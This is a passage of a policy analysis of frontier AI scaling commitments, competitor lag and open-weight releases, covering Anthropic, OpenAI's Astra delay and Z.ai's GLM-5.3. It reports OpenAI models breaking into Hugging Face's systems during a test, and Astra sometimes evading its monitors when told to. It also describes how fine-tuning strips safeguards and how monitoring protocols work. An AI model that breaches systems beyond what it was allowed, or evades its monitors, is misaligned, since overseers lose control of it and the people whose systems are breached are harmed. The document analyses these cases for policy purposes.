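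A single open developer could prevent that. To show that it had contained the risk, it would have to argue that neither misuse nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely, which it could hardly do after publishing them. If that developer were four months behind, it would soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic would have no duty to delay even if OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards. If it were 24 months behind, Anthropic could reasonably leave it out, and the promise would apply. With a 12-month lag, either outcome would be possible.

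This effect of a short lag is more serious than the loss of the first promise, because a leader rarely has a long lead over every other company, but the leading closed developers could plausibly agree on safeguards. Under the present wording, the company with the weakest protections can release them all from the promise. Anthropic could reduce this problem by defining how close a competitor has to be to count, or by treating an open developer's future release as a deadline for joint work instead of a reason to drop it.

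In the third situation, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay in the meantime. This commitment is modest, but it covers models of any capability and does not depend on the length of the lag. It could also apply to an open developer's methods.

None of the three covers the most dangerous common situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised any delay in that case.

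### Biological safeguards and marginal risk

Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, on any model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. An open-weight model with the same ability would reduce the benefit of these protections, but Anthropic would still have to keep them under the policy.

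A second biological threshold covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example of what it means by "otherwise": a world in which people have access only to the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can cross the threshold even if open-weight models already offer the same help. Raman and colleagues recommend this sort of baseline. But crossing the threshold commits Anthropic only to extending its existing protections to more uses, identifying likely routes to an attack and advising policymakers, not to a delay.

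Anthropic has also set rules for using rivals' models to justify its own decisions. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge in it when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. In that case it must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

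When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Anthropic can still release a model under these rules, but it is harder to quietly use a short lag as an excuse because the company has to make its argument in public and get more people to agree.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that it faces a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

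Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act, but this did not happen in biology. The company explains that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

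Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the main aims of these policies were to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of them. In his view, a promise works well when its goal is ambitious but achievable. Stopping models from helping with biological weapons was such a goal, and the policy got many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on filters they might otherwise have neglected. Protecting the weights against states was not achievable within the expected time unless the company stopped development, possibly for years, so the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed the next threshold.

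Karnofsky also thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances but does not trust anyone to describe them well enough in advance. This argument is strongest when the lag is short, since a company with a two-year lead could pause for a year and still be ahead.

Critics reply that Anthropic broke a promise. Employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company, and some critics believe people made career decisions based on that. They argue that if Anthropic could drop one commitment when it became inconvenient, it can drop the new ones too. Critics also question whether a company that moves as fast as careless ones can still call itself careful. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it,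 although the policy's text had included the exception for rivals.

Anthropic could have kept the old promise until a rival forced it to use the exception. Williams and Freund think this would have given the company a reason to argue that a dangerous model added little risk even when it added a lot. They prefer an open change of policy to a promise Anthropic probably would not have kept.

The conditions in the new policy are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, whether its rivals' safeguards are strong and whether its own case for safety is good enough. An outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Karnofsky sees the commitments about competitors mainly as a signal of the company's intentions, with limited downsides and benefits.

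Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, but they still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They argue that Anthropic could have made more promises of its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They write that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

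Their overall judgement is reasonable when rivals are a few months behind, because a promise of a long pause would be hard to keep and easy for others to exploit. The collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic limited the first promise to automated research. A company with a long lead would also have time to delay a model that helped people make new biological weapons, and Anthropic has not promised to do so.

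### Rivals' releases in other companies' policies

OpenAI first published its scaling commitment, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during the development of a Critical model. These requirements apply whether or not OpenAI is ahead.

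The exception applies if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI could then lower its own requirements if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

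Open-weight models make the last two conditions easy to meet. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, removing a filter from a closed one adds little risk. And almost any filter on a closed model protects better than one that users can remove from an open model.

OpenAI could arguably have used this exception already. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cyber. By June, GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from February on AISI's short tasks. OpenAI reports that it has instead strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch. A company's written exceptions show the minimum it has promised, and it may do more.

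Google DeepMind and Meta also took rivals into account in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, since they protect society only if other developers adopt them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta based its highest threshold on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If an open-weight model already provides the same help, the next model is less likely to meet that threshold.

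A short lag therefore weakens these commitments at different times. Anthropic can decline to delay if it expects a rival soon. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after a rival has released a model. Under Meta's 2025 wording, an existing model could keep a new one from crossing the threshold.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By then its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which it had mostly written in 2023. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It described its safeguards again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. Its rules on rivals are therefore still those of April 2025.

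OpenAI does not expect to slow the field by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for leading companies to act together and for governments to change the incentives those companies face. Its position on this point is close to Anthropic's.

### The Astra delay

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, a conclusion it had come to the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing work on its own models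 because of cyber risk.

OpenAI had already paused training after a separate incident in July, when several of its models, not including Astra, broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of cyber skills. The company had reduced the models' refusals for the test. It described the pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

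| What OpenAI paused | How long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Partly restored "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical capability |
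| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Stricter standards for training |
| Some smaller experimental training | Still paused on 1 September | Stricter standards for training |

Press accounts separate the two causes less clearly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects the pause with the Critical threshold and reports OpenAI's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to make its systems more secure. The incident alone might have led to that pause, so the written threshold explains the restrictions on Astra from 7 August more clearly than it explains the pause.

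On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice. The threshold delayed the release by at most 27 days, but the exact delay is unknown because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date.

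OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also isolated risky research from the internet, encrypted stored versions of the model and required alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

Monitoring was the most expensive addition. Automated systems now check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the checks use about 20% as much computing as the activity they monitor. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting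 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The test results are encouraging but limited. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never tried. OpenAI cautioned in a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

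Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted users access for security work, received GPT-6 Astra first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers and software developers would get it "in the coming days". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch OpenAI allowed defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but blocked users from creating working attacks. A small group of testers had the advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. On 5 November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for security work.

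### What an open follower could undo

A 27-day delay is 13% to 22% of the four-to-seven-month cyber lag that AISI estimates. If that estimate holds for Astra, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027, or up to a month earlier if the delay did not slow open-weight developers. GLM-5.3's weights came out during the delay, on 28 August, but it is much weaker than Astra at building attacks.

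The improvements to OpenAI's own research systems will still be useful after an open-weight model catches up, because they make another break-in during training or testing less likely. During testing, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. Once the maintainers fix those flaws, no later model can exploit them.

The stronger safeguards protect against misuse only temporarily, but that protection should last much longer than the delay did. If OpenAI had released Astra on 7 August with its older safeguards, attackers could have started trying to get round them immediately. The company spent up to 27 days on stronger ones, which made misuse harder for the months until an open-weight model matches Astra. The delay gave most defenders no head start, because they could not use the model either. They began to benefit in September,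 and the security organisations with special access benefited most.

An open developer that reaches Astra's level could undo the effect of OpenAI's refusals, filters and limits on cyber functions by publishing its own weights. Those restrictions would then mostly inconvenience OpenAI's customers. People who downloaded the open model could also repeat the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face, on machines OpenAI does not control.

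## Whether commitments can reach open developers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments would protect people for longer if the companies that publish weights made similar ones. Many supporters of scaling commitments hope for this, and think a commitment matters most as a template that other developers copy and legislators turn into law. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber. With a lag that short, much of a commitment's value against misuse depends on whether open developers follow it. If the lag were several years, a commitment would prevent a lot of misuse even if nobody copied it.

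### Who has copied the template

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Several signatories have released open-weight models, among them Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral, and Z.ai, which was known as Zhipu when it signed.

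Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but have kept them unevenly. Amazon and Meta published frameworks with thresholds in February 2025, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta then released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no tests for dangerous capabilities. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, and at the end of 2025 none appeared to have public thresholds for releasing weights.

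Whether commitments reach open developers matters because a month's delay by the leading open developer gives defenders more time than a month's delay by a closed one. If pass-through is 0.3, a closed developer that holds a model back for three months delays the matching open-weight model by about 27 days. The same decision by the leading open developer delays public access to its weights by the full three months, unless another open developer reaches the same level first.

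Z.ai was in that position in August 2026. Its GLM-5.3 was much better at building attacks than Kimi K3, the other leading open-weight model. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. By that measure, Z.ai could have kept the weights private for about seven more weeks without another open-weight model overtaking GLM-5.3.

### The delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said selected security partners would evaluate it first because its skills "create clear dual-use risks", according to a statement quoted on the site traeai. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also promised to strengthen the safeguards and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights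 before.

According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), Z.ai announced the release on 28 August and said it had added two weeks of security evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. The Italian company noze dates the files to 25 August, which would make the delay eleven days.

The clearest change was in the licence. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same, but it requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review, defined by Z.ai, before hosting the model for others. KIberblick observes that the clause targets the largest cloud companies. They might add filters to pass the review, but criminals can ignore the licence and run the model on their own or rented machines. Özcan and colleagues mention an earlier failure of this kind, in which Chinese military researchers allegedly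 used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released around the same time, has a plain MIT licence without that condition. By 2 September people had downloaded it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model.

It is much less clear whether the model itself became safer. Z.ai's model card gives no results from the two weeks of evaluation, and KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. In July, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build cyberattacks. A month after GLM-5.3's release, Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, could still get past its safeguards in most of their tests. Without a test of the version from 14 August, nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the extra work helped.

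The promise to reserve sensitive functions for verified users could hold only on Z.ai's own service, because anyone who downloads the weights gets those functions too. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people would use or change the model.

The launch did give defenders some help. On a disclosure site that went online with the announcement, Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, Axios reported. Some were in the Linux kernel. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But the delay before release was short, at 7% to 11% of AISI's estimate of the cyber lag. Z.ai copied the idea of holding back a dangerous model, but not the rule for deciding when it is safe to release, which a scaling commitment depends on. It set a release date without saying which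 test results would have stopped the release.

### Safeguards that can survive release

Attackers can avoid filters, account checks and monitoring once the weights are public, so an open developer has to rely on what it does before release.

Of the safeguards for open weights, removing hazardous text from the training data has the best evidence so far. The model never learns what the text contains, so an attacker cannot bring the knowledge back by switching off a refusal. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and Concordia AI, reviews several recent studies of this method. In those studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers tried to add protections after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

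Filtering has limits because an attacker can give the model the removed documents while it works, for example through a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know which texts produce which abilities, or how to find all the dangerous texts in a very large collection.

The method probably suits biology much better than cyber. Some of the help a model could give with a biological weapon depends on specialised facts, which a developer can try to leave out. Skill at attacking software grows out of general programming ability, which developers want their models to have. GLM-5.3 also gained its cyber skills by practising tasks after the main stage of training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to grow so much. Filtering the original training text would not have prevented that growth. Leaving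 the security tasks out of the later training might have done so, but Z.ai wanted the model to be good at them.

Developers can also try to build safeguards that fine-tuning does not remove. They aim to make removing the safeguards almost as expensive as retraining the model, but nobody has yet done this reliably. Methods that try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A small number of harmful examples can also undo trained refusals, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary data.

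Z.ai and Concordia AI add that the tests can make such a safeguard look more durable than it is. They also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed. Weak safeguards therefore matter most for the models closest to the frontier.

For this reason, an open developer should test the most dangerous version of its model that someone else could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai and Concordia AI want developers to try fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, merging with other models and several other kinds of tampering. They also recommend testing again after any material change to the training methods or tools, because further training alone can improve a model a great deal, as it did with GLM-5.3. A worst-case test gives the developer a sound basis for deciding whether to publish the model, but it does not make the model safer, and its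 result can go out of date as attackers find better methods.

Some companies offer protection that users can add themselves. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It can help a business that wants to run an open-weight model responsibly, but an attacker will leave it out.

An open developer that finds a biological danger early enough may be able to train a model without the dangerous knowledge. If a model's cyber skills make it dangerous, the only dependable safeguard at present is to keep the weights private, at least until defenders are better prepared.

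### Rules for deciding when to publish

Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework later in 2026, after the GLM-5.3 launch. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and sorts them into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after harmful fine-tuning | Full release |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra safeguards | Staged release, or access only for approved users |
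| Red | Unacceptable | No release until a new evaluation |

To classify a model's risk, a developer considers what the model could do after tampering, who might misuse it, where people would run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The threshold is lower than for a closed model, because nobody can supervise an open-weight model after release.

Because the framework considers society's resilience, a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable in six months if defenders have repaired their systems by then. An open developer could therefore give defenders early access and publish the weights when the most important repairs are finished. But weights become available everywhere at once, and a hospital in one country may need years longer than a bank in another. The framework leaves the developer to decide when defenders are ready. It also combines its four factors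 through "holistic judgment" instead of a fixed test, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken the rules.

Staged release has a similar problem. Giving the model to approved users first preserves many of the benefits of openness, but if the full weights are released later, the final risk is lower only if something has improved in the meantime. Z.ai and Concordia AI present the GLM-5.3 launch as a good example of staged release. By their reasoning, the remaining risk depends largely on how well the model's trained refusals withstand tampering, and the research they cite shows that refusals withstand it poorly.

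The framework also bases the amount of testing on where a model stands relative to the closed frontier. Models beyond it need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, models level with it need standard tests, and models well below it need only light checks. An open developer's duties therefore grow as the lag shrinks, while Anthropic's promise to delay becomes less likely to apply. If both kinds of developer followed their own rules, some responsibility would shift from closed developers to open ones.

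*Beyond the Binary*, which came out in July 2025, before most of these models existed, also proposes several tiers of openness. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want developers to show credible evidence that a model's risks can be managed before they open it. They want safety institutes to set the thresholds and governments to enforce safeguards.

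Özcan and colleagues' proposal would not restrict most open-weight models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and they think it makes no sense to treat all ten as equally risky. Both proposals would therefore restrict only a handful of models a year. If the lag is short, neither can work unless nearly every leading open developer accepts it, because attackers need a model from only one developer that doesn't.

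### What people gain from open weights

Any rule that keeps weights private also makes models harder for outsiders to study and check. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights themselves, not just access through a developer's online service. Outsiders can check an open-weight model for flaws and compare what they find with the developer's claims. With Claude or GPT models, they usually have to trust the company or work with the access it allows.

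Open-weight models also let a hospital or law firm keep sensitive records on its own machines, and let people use AI where internet access is poor. Speakers of less common languages can adapt these models to their needs when a large company would not. Users can also avoid unwanted refusals, such as one that KIberblick describes, in which a commercial model would not analyse a flaw in an open-source maintainer's own software.

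Competition is another benefit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a cost of $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Because anyone except very large companies may host GLM-5.3 without a review, its price also does not depend on a single seller.

Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models. They cite an estimate that open-source software could add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, which suggests that the benefits of open-weight models could be large. But models differ from ordinary software in cost and risk, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

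Many of these benefits would remain if the release were delayed. A model released six months late is still useful for research, translation and private records, and approved laboratories could study the weights before release. A delay would do more harm to competition, because customers pay for current models, and to defenders who aren't approved for early access.

The concern about concentrated power is harder to address. If a few companies or governments decide who may have the best models, they gain influence over everyone else, even if they approve most requests. A rule that applied only above a high threshold and expired after a set time would limit that influence but not remove it. People who worry most about concentrated power may reasonably prefer to accept more risk of misuse.

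### Laws on open models

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making a scaling commitment compulsory for open developers. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not its weights are public. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to the businesses that use open-weight models, because developers can hardly monitor these models after release.

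GLM-5.3 might fall below that line. *GLM-5*, an article about an earlier model in the series, gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

GLM-5.3 has the same number of active parameters. If its base model was trained on a similar amount of text, pretraining used about a third less compute than the European threshold. Later training may have pushed the total over it. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, but it has to notice the danger first.

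California's SB-53 sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, almost 15 times the estimate for GLM-5.3. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers open-weight models but does not forbid publishing them, and its security provisions cover only unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. An efficient open developer could publish a model that is highly capable of cyberattacks while staying below both states' thresholds. A rule based on tested capabilities would match the danger better than one based on compute, though regulators would need the staff to run the tests.

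The federal government has done less about open weights. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's new voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently does not cover open ones. This leaves out the models whose developers have the fewest ways to correct a mistake. Axios reported the same month that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

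GLM-5.3 intensified the American debate over a ban. Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned on 17 August that open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. Donweb reported that Nathan Lambert thought the case for a ban was weaker because no serious attacks using GLM-5.3 were publicly known by October.

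A general ban on open weights would also cover many models that pose much less danger. When American and British testers ran Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models without safeguards did so on an average of 20 tasks. Unlike a ban, a threshold could distinguish Kimi K3 from a model like GLM-5.3.

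American law can reach Hugging Face, which is based in New York, and American companies that host or use a model. It cannot easily reach a developer in Beijing, and Chinese sites can host the same files. Withdrawing a model after release would achieve little, since Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. To keep dangerous weights private, a government has to act before the release, and for most of the leading open-weight models that government is China's.

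Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, notes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but they concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights. They cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little about someone abroad who downloads a model's weights. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI.

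TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends that open developers and the communities around them set clearer rules on disclosing risks, forbidden uses and security duties. Z.ai's delay and its framework are further signs of change in this direction. If Beijing made such rules binding, it could slow the spread of dangerous abilities more than any American law on open weights, because most of the strongest open developers are Chinese. But Beijing would have to accept that Chinese companies might lose users to less careful rivals.

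### Chip controls and the lag

The United States can also try to lengthen the lag by limiting China's access to advanced chips, which does not require open developers to agree to anything. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the newest chips and the data to develop a competitive frontier model. Lambert also sees a chip shortage at Chinese companies, though they have kept up well.

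Z.ai is the best evidence that export controls cannot stop a determined developer. The United States put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, which cut it off from Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. *GLM-5* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai trained the GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips from Huawei. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 within the year. The controls may still have slowed Z.ai down, since nobody knows what it would have built with as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

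The earlier formula for the lag gives a rough idea of how much controls could achieve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, then halving the followers' computing adds

log 2 / log k years

to the lag. With k at 5, this is about five months, as much as the whole cyber lag on some estimates. But the same formula predicted a lag of a year when the measured one was four to six months, so followers seem to make up at least half of the difference through distillation, published research and better methods. If they did the same here, halving their computing would add about two months.

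Halving China's computing would take very strict export controls, and these would not affect open developers in America or Europe. The controls also affect only the people who train models, because an attacker anywhere can rent chips to run a model once its weights are public. Tighter controls also encourage Chinese companies to switch to Huawei's chips, which makes later controls less effective. Z.ai already publishes instructions for running GLM-5.3 on them.

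Chip controls and commitments by open developers can work together, since both delay when attackers can download a dangerous model. Z.ai has shown that a company under American sanctions will sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons. If each halving of China's computing power adds two months of delay, defenders would gain more from a promise by the leading open developer to wait three months before release than from one such halving. This assumes that defenders get access to the model during the wait and that no other open developer releases a comparable one first.
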